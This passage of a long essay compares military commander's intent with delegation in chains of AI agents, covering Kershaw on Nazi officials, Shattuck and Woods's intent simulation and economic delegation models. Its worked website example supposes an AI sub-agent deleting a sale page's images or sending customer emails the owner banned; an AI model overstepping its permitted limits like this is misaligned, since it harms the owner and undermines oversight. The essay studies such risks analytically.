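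Out of context, the initiative Nazi officials took to advance Hitler's aims resembles the initiative the Army prefers. Kershaw argues that in practice it drove the regime to ever greater extremes. Hitler's aims were broad, such as purifying the nation of its supposed racial enemies, and officials could expect approval for almost any measure that advanced them. Ambitious officials therefore competed to go further than one another. People with no interest in the ideology also advanced it when they denounced a neighbour or ruined a business rival.

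In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed, Hitler asked only that his regional party leaders be able to report in ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to be first. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and thought it necessary to consult Hitler. Greiser, who had already recommended the murder of 100,000 Jews, replied that there was no need to ask again, because Hitler had told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgement. He was applying to Poles a permission that Hitler had given him for Jews.

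Kershaw presents Hitler as an active participant who set the tone in his speeches, approved the November 1938 pogrom that Joseph Goebbels had instigated, and authorised the killing of disabled people in a few typed lines on his private notepaper. More than 70,000 people had died under that authorisation by mid-1941. Kershaw argues that Hitler did not need to push, because others were already supplying proposals and the institutions that might have stopped them had lost their power.

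Ingesson found something similar among the SS units that guarded the concentration camps. Their commander, Theodor Eicke, trained them to despise compassion and removed those he thought too soft. The guards' attitudes matched the regime's aims so closely that they went beyond its expectations, and some devised new methods of killing.

A clearer statement of Hitler's intent would not have spared the victims, because the intent was murderous. His vagueness did affect who took the initiative and how fast the violence grew. Many of these officials would pass both tests of faithfulness, since they served their leader's purpose and he set them few limits. Those tests measure loyalty to the person who gave the order, so a subordinate can pass them while doing terrible things.

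### How the purpose travelled and what limited it

The table compares how people in each case learned the purpose, and what restrained them.

| Case | Source of the purpose | How it reached the people who acted | Limits on them |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trafalgar | Nelson | In writing, to each captain | A fallback rule that named one action |
| Suvla | Hamilton | A conversation and written orders to Stopford, then further orders to the divisions | Not the main difficulty |
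| The Marne | Moltke | By word of mouth, through Hentsch | Unrecorded and still in dispute |
| Nordbat 2 | Henricsson, from the UN mandate | Directly, in training and by radio | Detailed rules that the battalion often ignored |
| Nazi officials | Hitler | Speeches, remarks and guesswork | Few, and fewer over time |

Restating an order is risky, as Hammersley's confusion shows, but it doesn't explain every failure. At Suvla the emphasis had already changed between Hamilton's conversation with Stopford and the written orders. Nelson avoided both problems by giving the same text, containing both the plan and the fallback rule, to the people who would act on it.

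Guessing what a superior wants is harder to judge. The army expected general staff officers to know what their chief would want, and Willikens asked much the same of agriculture officials. Captain Simson had to work out what his commander's priority meant for three nurses. His guess stayed close to a purpose Henricsson had stated in public, and he checked with the battalion before acting on it. Greiser's guess went much further, and he argued against checking.

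The harm a mistaken or ruthless subordinate could do depended most on the limits he faced. Nordbat 2 ignored its rules, but its superiors could still threaten to replace a commander. Each new commander also brought his own approach, and the fourth was more cautious. In Nazi Germany, the courts and the civil service increasingly joined in, so an official with a more extreme idea met less and less resistance.

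### Why these cases prove little by themselves

A historian who knows the result can usually find a decision that seems to have caused it. HistoryNet lists several "what if" questions that people still ask about the Marne, including whether Moltke should have attacked on both wings and whether Britain would have stayed out if Germany had respected Belgian neutrality. Hentsch's mission is only one possible cause of the defeat, and even a perfectly written instruction would not have closed the gap between the German armies.

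The other cases also have more than one possible explanation. Nelson's captains were experienced, and their crews might have beaten the enemy fleet without the memorandum. Stopford's troops were new to battle and some were short of water, so they might not have reached the hills in time even with a clearer order.

Of these works, Ingesson's study examines causes most carefully, because it compares Nordbat 2 with the Dutch battalion at Srebrenica. Both units served under the same mandate and regional command, and both had governments that tried to manage them from home. In July 1995 the Dutch failed to stop Bosnian Serb forces, who took the town and killed nearly 8,000 people. Ingesson attributes most of the difference to the units' habits. However, the Dutch had light infantry in a surrounded enclave, while Nordbat 2 had tanks. A closer comparison is within Nordbat 2, whose fourth rotation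 became more cautious under the same mandate, but the war was also intensifying by then.

Writers also choose which cases to study, and an admiral who issued the same fallback rule and lost would be less likely to appear in a lesson on leadership. Ingesson reduced this bias by including failures and atrocities as well as successes, but he selected only famous or infamous units whose decisions had political consequences. His eight cases can show that a unit's habits sometimes matter a great deal, but not how often a battalion with the same habits does nothing remarkable.

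The surviving records are biased. Hentsch wrote the only contemporary account of his mission when he already had reason to defend it. Hamilton blamed the failure at Suvla on his subordinates' hesitation, but he was responsible for the campaign and for the headquarters that had issued the confusing orders.

Each battle also happened only once, with one set of officers. To find out how often subordinates misread an intent, someone has to give the same order to many of them and compare what they do.

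## What tests and surveys of officers have found

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a simulation in which company commanders met events that their orders had not foreseen. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, and David Woods of Ohio State University compared each response with the one the battalion commander wanted, and found a match in 34% of cases.

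### A simulation with four battalions

Woods had reason to expect that written plans would not cover every situation. In a 1987 field study, he and two colleagues observed technicians working with an expert system, a program that prescribes steps from stored rules. The technicians had departed from the prescribed steps in 78% of the cases they solved correctly. Woods also found that some nuclear power plant operators erred by following a rule after circumstances had changed, and others by abandoning it without knowing enough to improvise.

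Four active-duty U.S. Army battalions, each with four company commanders, took part in the simulation. Two were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed they were practising how to write orders.

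An investigator read the orders and wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's overall aim. In the other, they succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. In the river example, a company might be unable to reach its hill but still be able to use a neighbouring hill to keep fire off the bridge. Or it might take the hill without a fight and have to choose between staying and moving on. According to the researchers, the battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide a response to both reports.

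The battalion commanders read the reports and explained what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then worked through the same reports, thinking aloud on video. Each battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched those expectations. Several former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers and commented on how each battalion handled intent.

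Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%) as matches. Shattuck and Woods then excluded six of the 17. In three, the company commander had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wished, but only because they had misread the information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a response substantially different from their own because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

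### What separated the successful officers

The company commanders whose responses matched first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Those whose responses didn't match generally didn't mention the intent statement.

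Some of the mismatches came from poor tactics. One officer decided to move his company without enough time, and the enemy would have struck its flank on the way. A few officers refused to act until they had more information, and some ignored what they had been told about enemy units. Others stuck to their assigned mission even though a major event on a neighboring part of the battlefield had put the battalion commander's larger aim at risk. The officers who stuck to their mission made the first of the two mistakes that Woods found among nuclear operators, and the officer who moved his company made the second.

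Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant. A company commander who understands "delay" differently from the battalion commander can follow the order exactly as written and still do something the battalion commander did not want.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Those who had served longer did not match their commanders more often. This fits poorly with the Army's view that shared understanding grows with shared experience, although a group of 16 officers is too small to reveal a modest effect. Months in post are also a poor measure of how often the two officers had talked through a decision.

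The simulation can't show how much the intent statement helped, because every company commander had one. The successful officers consulted it, but officers careful enough to reread an order may also be better tacticians. A comparison group given the same tasks but no intent statement would have distinguished between these explanations.

All the company commanders had briefed their plans back to the battalion commander before the unexpected events, but most of their responses still didn't match on the stricter count. A back-brief on how the battle is expected to go doesn't reveal what a subordinate will do when it goes differently. Shattuck and Woods therefore recommend checking understanding with hypothetical situations. Shattuck later turned the simulation into a training exercise in which a battalion's executive officer writes three to five surprise reports, and the commander and subordinates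 compare their recorded answers.

### A matching answer and a good answer

In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), Keith Stewart of Canada's defence research agency criticised how the responses were scored. The battalion commanders appear to have judged whether a response matched the course of action they had in mind, but a response could differ from it and still fall within their intent. Stewart suggests that some of the 15 rejected responses may have fallen within the commanders' intent, and that the three "right lines" responses probably did.

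A test that marks down a different method may penalise the very initiative that mission command asks for. The count changes with the question.

| Question about each response | Responses that pass | Share of 32 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Did the battalion commander accept it? | 17 | 53% |
| Did the battalion commander accept it, leaving out matches by coincidence? | 14 | 44% |
| Was it also substantially the same as the battalion commander's own answer? | 11 | 34% |

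The 53% is more useful than the 34% for judging whether a delegation was faithful, because faithfulness depends on the final action. The three officers who stayed in place by mistake did what their commander wanted, but their responses should not count as evidence that the intent got through, because the same misreading would lead them to act wrongly in another situation. The 53% may still understate faithfulness, since Shattuck and Woods do not report how many of the rejected responses would have served the battalion commander's purpose.

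But Stewart's objection doesn't excuse all of them. The company that moved too late would have been hit in the flank whatever its commander intended, and the officers who stuck to their mission let a larger aim fail.

A sensible choice can also go wrong if other units are relying on a different one. Shattuck and Woods stress that a company must act at the right time and place relative to its neighbours, since decisions officers make in isolation can combine to defeat the whole plan. In the river example, if A Company left its hill for the ridge without telling anyone, B Company would be protecting the flank of a company that had moved.

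Shattuck wants a subordinate to respond as the senior commander would if the commander could see the same situation. Stewart grants that this helps coordination, but thinks it may suppress good ideas that fall within the intent. He describes an alternative by Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo, in which the senior commander reads the subordinates' orders and judges only whether they use the available forces to best serve the intent, so a surprising plan could pass. Nobody had yet tried the method when Stewart wrote, and it would still rely on the commander to judge the plan fairly.

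The sample is small. A 95% interval around 11 out of 32 runs from about 20% to 52%, and the real uncertainty is wider because each officer supplied two responses and four battalion commanders did all the judging. The simulation gives good reason to believe that a clear statement of intent often fails to produce the expected decision, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for other armies, let alone for other kinds of delegation.

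### Other tests of shared intent

Stewart's review covers several later tests, which used different measures. In one of these, an Australian Army experiment called Headline 2000, Peter Murphy gave brigade commanders and their subordinates short descriptions of new events and four possible reactions to each. The officers ranked the reactions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. Some teams agreed closely, but in one case three subordinates agreed with one another and not with their superior. Comparing answers among themselves would only have made them more confident in the wrong one.

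Andrew Leggatt tested more than 100 people in a multinational exercise whose headquarters was spread over several countries. On each of four days, the exercise commander, a U.S. Marine major general, chose six statements about his intent, and the participants marked each one true or false. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Participants at sites in non-English-speaking countries did worse than the others but were just as confident.

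The staff teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best because they were better at rejecting false statements. They were no better than the other teams at recognising what the commander did want. Stewart suggests that this is because commanders concentrate in their orders on what they want, so recognising what they don't want depends more on unwritten knowledge. Leggatt's data can't confirm this explanation. If Stewart is right, people who know a commander only through the written order will have most difficulty with the limits that the order leaves out.

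In an experiment by Jeffrey Thomas and colleagues with American and Singaporean officers, teams with basic software distinguished true from false statements better than teams with a more advanced set of shared tools. The researchers had expected the opposite. They treated knowledge of the commander's intent and knowledge of the situation as equivalent, so the result may be better evidence about situation reports than about purpose.

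In another multinational experiment, Philip Farrell and colleagues compared a headquarters in one place with one spread across several sites. Observers rated how well the staff understood the commander's orders and guidance. The headquarters in one place scored higher at five of six points, and understanding generally improved in both as the experiment went on. The staff's ratings of whether other teams acted consistently with the commander's intent also rose over the three weeks. These ratings measure perceived consistency, and Leggatt's participants had already shown that confidence can be misplaced. As of Stewart's review, no one had validated a measure of shared intent, so nobody could say how much a team needed.

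### How commanders write their intent

Shattuck divides the use of intent into four stages. The senior commander formulates and communicates an intent, and the subordinate interprets and implements it. Most officers do all four, because a battalion commander who interprets the brigade's intent must then formulate one for the companies.

He complained that Army schools taught mainly how to formulate intent. Students wrote an intent statement as part of an order and briefed it to an instructor, but had almost no chance to practise interpreting or implementing one. Those skills are hard to teach in a classroom because they depend on the people and the situation. The subordinate also has to apply the words to circumstances that neither officer imagined when the commander wrote them.

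In the 1990s, combat officers at two Army schools disagreed about what an intent statement was. Some said it had five elements, others two, and others that it consisted of purpose, method and end state. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, collected 97 real statements and found they ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Army doctrine expects soldiers two echelons down to remember the statement under fire, which they could hardly do with one of 484 words.

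Content was a problem as well as length. According to Klein, a message about a plan may give only the procedure, or may also include the goals, rationale, constraints and other considerations. He uses the term "anti-goals" for outcomes the commander does not want, which are similar to limits. Leggatt's result suggests that anti-goals are the part of an intent that outsiders are most likely to miss.

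A brigade commander at the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground at Fort Irwin, California, took pride in his intent statements. One began with its purpose, to protect the corps's rear and the build-up of the forces that would follow, but most of the rest was method. It specified which hill one battalion should seize and which way it should block, and how a task force should fix and envelop the enemy's advance guard. It also specified where artillery, aircraft and mines would push the enemy and what ground to take afterwards. Only the last sentence described the end state. A subordinate who could not complete one of the listed tasks would have failed to achieve the intent as written, even if they had found a better way to protect the corps.

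At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked the same brigade commander to clarify his unit's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander told him to take care of one thing, because otherwise another task force would not be able to get through. From this much shorter answer, the battalion commander learned who was depending on him and for what, which he would need to know if the plan collapsed.

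In *Commander's Intent*, Captain Joel Dotterer reports a similar habit among company commanders at the Combat Maneuver Training Center, the Army's exercise area in Germany. He writes that the trainers who followed units through their exercises too often heard lengthy guidance presented as intent, which made the intent hard to distinguish from the concept of the operation. He blames this for missions that fell short. His conclusion is an observer's judgement, and he gives no count of units that wrote short statements and did better.

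Shattuck and Woods explain the damage by distinguishing paths from states. An intent that lists steps sets out a path from the start of an operation to its end. If the enemy blocks that path, the subordinate can switch to a contingency plan if the planners foresaw the block, but otherwise the listed steps no longer help. They argue that an intent should describe the state to reach and the range of acceptable solutions, leaving subordinates to find their own way within it. In their simulation the method sections were often very specific, in line with what the Army then taught commanders to include. Their explanation of the failures supports officers such as Downes, who wanted method removed, but they didn't test that remedy by comparing battalions that included a method with battalions that left it out.

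A well-written intent can still be lost in communication. In the first chapter of *Command Intent*, Bernd Horn, a Canadian colonel, describes a case from his own battalion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The battalion had an order to get ready to move but no mission. Horn explained to his company commanders in detail the situation, the notice they could expect, and the probable tasks and locations, so that each company could load its vehicles accordingly. He stressed that everyone should be kept informed, and had televisions set up in the drill hall.

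Horn had given his orders in person and believed that he had removed the uncertainty. They passed through only one officer, the company commander, before reaching the platoon commanders. Months later Horn saw what one platoon commander had passed on. In three lines, the platoon commander had written that nobody knew what was happening, that the troops should be ready to move, and that they might do security tasks anywhere. This was not exactly false, but it was too vague for anyone to know how to pack a vehicle.

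### Intent that nobody writes down

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, argue that a written order expresses only a small part of what a commander wants. They spent a year in the mid-1990s talking to junior and senior commanders from all three services. The commanders valued their information systems but considered human skills, such as handling stress and building trust, more important.

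Pigeau and McCann divide intent into explicit and implicit parts. Explicit intent is what people communicate openly, in orders and in the questions and answers that follow. Implicit intent is the knowledge, expectations and beliefs with which a person interprets an order. If a commander orders a company to hold a hill until nightfall, the order need not tell the company how to dig in, whether to post sentries, or to report an attack. The company commander supplies these details without thinking of them as part of the order.

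A chapter by David Bryant and colleagues in *Command Intent* sets out Pigeau and McCann's scheme, which draws intent as a pyramid with the explicit part at the tip. Below it come personal experience, then military training and tradition, and at the base the culture in which the person grew up, including its moral values. They regard the tip as the most visible but least influential part. Common intent is everything a group shares across these levels, and they define command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action. On this view, people come to share intent mostly through schooling, training and daily contact, long before any particular order.

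The theory would explain several results. Two officers who attach different meanings to "delay" lack a shared implicit intent, and a longer order might not reveal the gap. Teams that work near a commander learn what that commander dislikes. The theory also implies that a short order is safe only when the reader already shares the writer's background. That is a strong assumption about soldiers from another country's army, and a stronger one about an AI sub-agent.

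Bryant and colleagues warn that much of the theory is untested. Nobody had shown that the layers differ in influence in the order of the pyramid, and the layers overlap, since a country's culture also shapes its army. They also warn that the argument could be circular, because if common intent is whatever makes command effective, then it is true by definition that effective command requires common intent. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure common intent separately from the success of the operation. Experiments on ordinary conversation do support the idea that people rely on shared knowledge to understand short messages, but few of them took place in large organisations.

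Researchers working with the U.S. Army tried to build implicit intent through training. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, note that two commanders could issue identical statements and mean different things by them. They designed a pocket-sized folding card for company commanders to use in spare moments in the field. The commander invents a situation, asks the platoon leaders and sergeants what they would do if some detail changed, and discusses the reasons for their answers.

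One of the sample scenarios concerns a personal matter rather than tactics. A deployed soldier has marital problems, and a comrade back from leave says he saw the soldier's wife flirting with other men. The comrade asks the commander whether to tell the soldier. The stated intent is the slogan "mission first, people always," which leaves the commander and the sergeants plenty of room to disagree.

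In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, cohesion and shared interpretation of the commander's intent both rose after a two-hour discussion using the card. One of Shattuck's company commanders, by comparison, had already served 21 months. Perhaps talking through reasons matters more than time spent together. In interviews, Orvis and colleagues noticed that many commanders asked one hypothetical question after another without discussing why an answer was or wasn't what they wanted. But the trial result doesn't show that the agreement lasts or that it holds in combat.

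### Whether armies practise mission command

The U.S. Army has surveyed its leaders every year since 2005. The Center for Army Leadership runs the survey to track attitudes to leadership and how well the Army develops its leaders. More than 16,800 uniformed leaders and about 2,900 civilians took part in 2011. The 2013 survey included mission command, and *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for military leaders from a later round.

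A 2013 survey bears on Shattuck's complaint about the schools. At least two-thirds of respondents thought Army courses were up to date, of good quality and well taught, but fewer graduates thought the courses were challenging or had improved their leadership. An officer can finish a well-run course able to write an intent statement but with no practice in acting on one.

Surveys of this size show what officers think of their superiors and their training, which a test of 16 officers can't do, but they are a poor way to find out whether subordinates understand their commander's intent. The four battalion commanders in the simulation said afterwards that it had given them a clear picture of how well they had communicated, so they presumably lacked one before. If a survey had asked them a month earlier, they could have sincerely answered that their subordinates understood them. Leggatt's participants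 at the non-English-speaking sites would have been just as confident that they themselves understood.

Other evidence on practice comes from people who compared armies or served in them. Horn wrote in 2008 that the Canadian Army had praised mission command in theory for years without necessarily demonstrating it in practice. Milley made a similar complaint about the U.S. Army. *Transforming Command* (Shamir, 2011) makes the widest comparison, covering the U.S., British and Israeli armies' attempts to adopt the German approach. It concludes that the three used it "with mixed success" and devotes a chapter to the gap between doctrine and practice.

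Shamir traces the differences to each army's older habits of command. In Shamir's account, American command drew on the practices of business corporations, the British wavered between extremes, and necessity shaped the Israelis. Copying the German rules into its manuals does not give an army the habits that made those rules work, which fits Pigeau and McCann's view that most of what officers share comes from outside the order.

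The Israeli case also shows the risk of giving commanders freedom without coordination. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map and tell him to be there within 48 hours without asking for more men or vehicles. His subordinates knew the end state but not what the neighbouring brigades needed from them, and on one occasion an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan wrote afterwards that his commanders' independence, without strong control, had made the army's capacity for misadventure "limitless".

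Technology has worked against mission command. The BESA Center's *Dr. Eitan Shamir's new book on Military Command* names the Revolution in Military Affairs, the expected transformation of war by information technology and precise weapons, among the factors that decided whether mission command took hold. Shattuck and Woods suggest why it might matter. An organisation that lacks the information for a task can either process more information or arrange the work so that it needs less. They expected enthusiasts for technology to choose the first course, which they thought would probably lead to more centralised control. A general who can watch every company on a screen can more easily give orders directly and has less need to explain the purpose to company commanders.

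## A worked delegation chain and the case for passing purpose

Shattuck and Woods's 34% match rate doesn't show how much an intent statement helps. The website example allows a cleaner comparison because only the worker's brief changes. It shows what a careful worker could work out from each brief, but not how often real agents would do so.

As before, the page-speed agent has told the worker to delete images older than 90 days, and some of those images belong to the page for Friday's sale. The owner has banned unapproved emails to customers. Suppose also that the worker can read all the website's files, delete or compress images, and use the shop's email account. The sale page is a draft until Friday, so its pictures don't yet appear on any public page.

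### Four briefs for the same worker

If the brief contains only the task, the worker has no reason to look at drafts and deletes the sale page's pictures with the rest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses "zone of indifference", a term from organisation studies, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking them over. An order to clear out old files falls well inside that zone. Current models comply with most requests that don't trigger a safety rule, so a small departure from the user's intent can pass down a chain without any agent questioning it.

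Suppose the brief adds the purpose one level up, "so that the pages load faster". The worker can now leave alone old images too small to slow anything down, but it still deletes the sale page's pictures, because the page loads faster without them. The worker is like the platoon leader who knew only that the company wanted enemy guns kept off the hill.

The purpose two levels up is a working sale page on Friday. A worker that knows this has a reason to look for the draft page and check which old images it uses. It can then keep those images, compress them so the page still loads quickly, and report the change. The page-speed agent can include this purpose in its brief only if the orchestrator has told it about the sale.

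The two-level brief still omits the ban on emails, and by mentioning the sale it gives the worker a new reason to send one. A worker that finds the mailing list might use it to tell customers about the sale. The page-speed agent could copy the ban into the brief, as the battalion commander copied the ban on damaging the bridge. But the ban would reach the worker only if the orchestrator and the page-speed agent each decided that a rule about email belongs in a message about images.

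Finally, suppose the software attaches the owner's message, word for word, to every brief. The worker's brief then includes the sale, the date and the ban. But the owner never mentioned speed, so the worker would keep the pictures but have no reason to compress them. The attached message works best alongside the purposes that the agents added as they passed the task down.

| What the worker receives besides the task | Sale page's pictures | Ban on emails |
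| :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | Deleted | Missing |
| One level up: fast pages | Deleted | Missing |
| Two levels up: a working sale page on Friday | Kept | Missing unless both agents copy it |
| The owner's message, word for word | Kept | Present |

Attaching the message takes up space in every sub-agent's context window, and the message may contain things the owner would rather not share widely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that tasks needing a lot of background expose more private information, while a task that needs none can go to a less trusted agent. A worker that reads the whole request may also try to fulfil all of it.

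### How restating loses a point

A simple model illustrates the advantage of the attached message. Suppose each restatement independently keeps a given point, such as the ban on emails, with probability *p*. The point then survives *k* restatements with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.9, it survives two restatements 81% of the time and three restatements 73% of the time. Claude Code's default limit of three layers of sub-agents allows three restatements. The 0.9 is invented, but the *MasDrift* benchmark tests for such losses with real agents.

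In the model, if a purpose and a limit each survive three restatements 73% of the time, both arrive in 53% of chains. In about 20% of chains, the purpose arrives without the limit, as it does for the worker who knows about the sale but not the ban.

If the owner's original message is attached, its words reach the worker unchanged however long the chain is, but the worker can still misread them. If the worker understands the ban nine times out of ten, that rate is the same at any depth. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had the battalion commander's own statement, so misreading can be a large problem even when nobody has restated the message. An agent may also find the owner's message harder to apply than a brief, because the owner wrote it for the orchestrator.

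Real restatements are probably not independent, because agents that run on the same model are likely to consider the same points irrelevant. Suppose half the points always survive and the other half survive each restatement with probability 0.8, so the average is still 0.9. After three restatements, 76% of all points remain, but only 51% of those in the half that can be lost. A rule about email in a chain of messages about images is likely to be in that half.

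### When the purpose is worth passing

A second illustrative model compares the benefit of knowing the purpose with its danger. The purpose helps when the plan doesn't fit the situation, which happens with probability *d*. In that case, the sub-agent finds a good response, worth *V*, with probability *a* if it doesn't know the purpose and *b* if it does. The expected benefit is therefore *d*(*b* − *a*)*V*.

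The danger is overreach, meaning that a sub-agent that knows the purpose does something nobody wanted it to do in order to achieve it. If knowing the purpose leads to an overreach with probability *o*, and the overreach costs *L*, the expected cost is *oL*. Passing the purpose is worthwhile when

*d*(*b* − *a*)*V* > *oL*.

Suppose the plan fails to fit one time in five (*d* = 0.2), passing the purpose raises the chance of a good response by 50 percentage points (*b* − *a* = 0.5), a good response is worth 1 (*V* = 1), and overreach happens once in a hundred briefs (*o* = 0.01). The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. If the loss from an overreach is five times the value of a good response (*L* = 5), the expected loss is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so passing the purpose is worthwhile. At *L* = 20, the expected loss is 0.2 and passing the purpose isn't worthwhile. The expected benefit and loss are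 equal at *L* = 10.

For the old images, the one-level purpose gives no benefit because *b* equals *a*. The worker deletes the sale page's pictures whether or not it knows that the pages should load faster. A very capable worker may also gain little. If it checks drafts unprompted and responds well 80% of the time, and the two-level purpose raises this to 90%, the benefit falls to 0.02. Passing on the purpose is then worthwhile only if the harm from an overreach is less than twice the value of a good response.

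Passing limits along with the purpose reduces the danger. If the worker also knows about the ban on emails, and this lowers *o* from 0.01 to 0.004, the expected loss at *L* = 20 falls from 0.2 to 0.08, and passing the purpose is worthwhile again. So passing a purpose without its limits can do more harm than passing no purpose, even when the same purpose would be useful with them.

The formula requires a value for *d*, but the agent writing the brief has to guess it. In the example, the orchestrator didn't know that the page-speed agent would order a deletion. The formula also leaves out the case in which the sub-agent can ask questions. A sub-agent that could reach the orchestrator in seconds would need less explanation in advance, which is also why the Army tells subordinates with a working radio to report before they depart from an order.

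### A brief as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. The parties therefore need to settle who will decide if something unforeseen happens.

A brief has the same kind of gap. "Delete images older than 90 days" doesn't account for an old image on a page that opens on Friday. The page-speed agent could add an exception for drafts, but only if it had thought of the problem. A worker that knows the purpose can decide cases the page-speed agent never considered.

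*Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) studies a principal, the person an agent acts for, who can commit in advance to who will make a decision but not to what the decision will be. If the principal keeps some of the decisions, the better-informed agent has a motive to slant its reports. Sharing control always makes the reports more informative when the activities are complements, meaning that each is worth more if the other goes well, and always makes them less informative when the activities are substitutes. Fast pages and a working sale page look like complements, since customers need both. But the result applies to a sub-agent only if its goals differ from those of the agent above it.

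### Deciding on the spot or reporting upwards

A superior who lacks local knowledge can let the subordinate decide, or ask for a report and then decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these options when the subordinate knows more but has somewhat different aims. The superior does better to delegate as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

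A small calculation shows why. Suppose the worker must choose how strongly to compress the sale page's pictures, from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). The right level is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the worker can see it. Because its brief mentions only speed, the worker prefers to compress 0.1 more than it should. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size.

If the page-speed agent lets the worker decide, every choice is 0.1 too high, which gives a loss of 0.01. If the agent decides without any information, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is about 0.083.

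Asking the worker falls between the two. The worker has a reason to overstate the right level, so the page-speed agent can't trust an exact figure. The most useful answer it can trust is whether the right level is above or below 0.3. It then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.15 if the answer is below and 0.65 if it is above. If the right level is exactly 0.3, the worker wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is about 0.031.

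| Who decides | Average cost |
| :- | :- |
| The worker, with a maximum of 0.9 | 0.009 |
| The worker, freely | 0.010 |
| The page-speed agent, after asking the worker | 0.031 |
| The page-speed agent, without asking | 0.083 |

The top row lets the worker choose any level up to 0.9, which is an example of threshold delegation. It does best because the cap binds only when the worker would otherwise compress almost everything. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek find that when the conflict is small, threshold delegation is the best arrangement for almost all distributions of the facts. The limits in mission command work much like the cap.

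In the calculation, the worker is biased because its brief told it to make pages fast and gave it no reason to care how the pictures look. If it knew about the sale, it might choose the right level, and the loss from letting it decide would fall towards zero. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that an imperfectly stated objective can still lead an agent away from what its designers wanted. An incomplete goal can do the same to a sub-agent. Passing on the purpose removes the conflict, which makes it safer to let the sub-agent decide.

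The purpose also affects what a subordinate investigates. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert chooses what to investigate before anyone makes a decision, and an expert with the right to decide learns which option they prefer and chooses it. A worker concerned only with speed will check the size of each image and never ask which page uses it.

Dessein's results are less favourable to limits. A principal who delegates but keeps a veto typically does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The owner's email rule works as a veto, because an agent may propose an email but not send it without approval. Read literally, the result suggests the owner should drop the rule.

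The advantage of delegating depends, however, on the kind of decision. In the calculation above, the worker chooses a point on a scale, so a slightly wrong choice does slight damage, whereas an email either goes out or doesn't. *Accept or Reject* models this second kind of choice and finds a case in which asking for the agent's recommendation produces the same outcome as delegating, so delegating has no advantage there. The owner may also have reasons that no agent knows about, such as a legal complaint from a customer, in which case the agent isn't the better-informed party. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that irreversible actions call for tighter control, and its examples include sending an external email and deleting a database. By that standard, the page-speed agent should also have been more careful about ordering the worker to delete images when compressing them might have been enough.

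In a 2000 working paper with the same title, Dessein gives intermediaries an important role because they can limit the loss of control under delegation while preserving enough communication. An orchestrator is also an intermediary between the owner and the workers. It can fill that role only if it retains what the owner wanted, and the first model shows how a chain of intermediaries can lose that information.

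### What a contractor must know

Computer scientists studied shared purposes long before language models. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) specify what agents must believe and intend to work together. Their main example is a dinner for which Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes a lasagna, and both make the dessert.

In their theory, the context of every action includes the constraints on it and the reason for it, such as the larger action it contributes to. If Dan makes tomato sauce for the lasagna, the sauce inherits the constraints on the whole dinner, so he can't choose a recipe that would delay the meal past seven o'clock. The reason helps him replan. If the sauce burns, he knows he needs something for the lasagna, which may not have to be another tomato sauce.

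Dan can also contract out part of the work, for example by paying his son five dollars to chop the onions. He must believe that the payment will get his son to do the job at the right time and under the right constraints, and that his son has a way of doing it. Dan must also avoid getting in his son's way. In another of their examples, Kate can't plan to drive to a meeting on Monday afternoon if she expects a mechanic to change her car's oil then.

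Dan must want his son to succeed with the onions, but his son may be chopping them just for the money and needn't care about the lasagna. In a shared plan, by contrast, Kate and Dan are both committed to the dinner as a whole and to each other's success, and both know that each part is for the dinner.

So a contractor must work within the constraints but doesn't need to know the purpose. Three of the four briefs don't meet even this standard, because they leave out the owner's ban on emails. Adding the purpose to a brief makes the worker more like a collaborator, but the worker still needs the constraints to be a good contractor.

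Grosz and Kraus also explain why a shared purpose can't prevent every conflict. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's recipe calls for mushrooms, she may plan to use all of them in her appetizer. To rule out such clashes, Kate and Dan would have to work out every way the other might cook or tell each other every detail, and neither is practical. Grosz and Kraus leave designers to decide how much agents should share, and expect them to require more sharing when failures are more serious.

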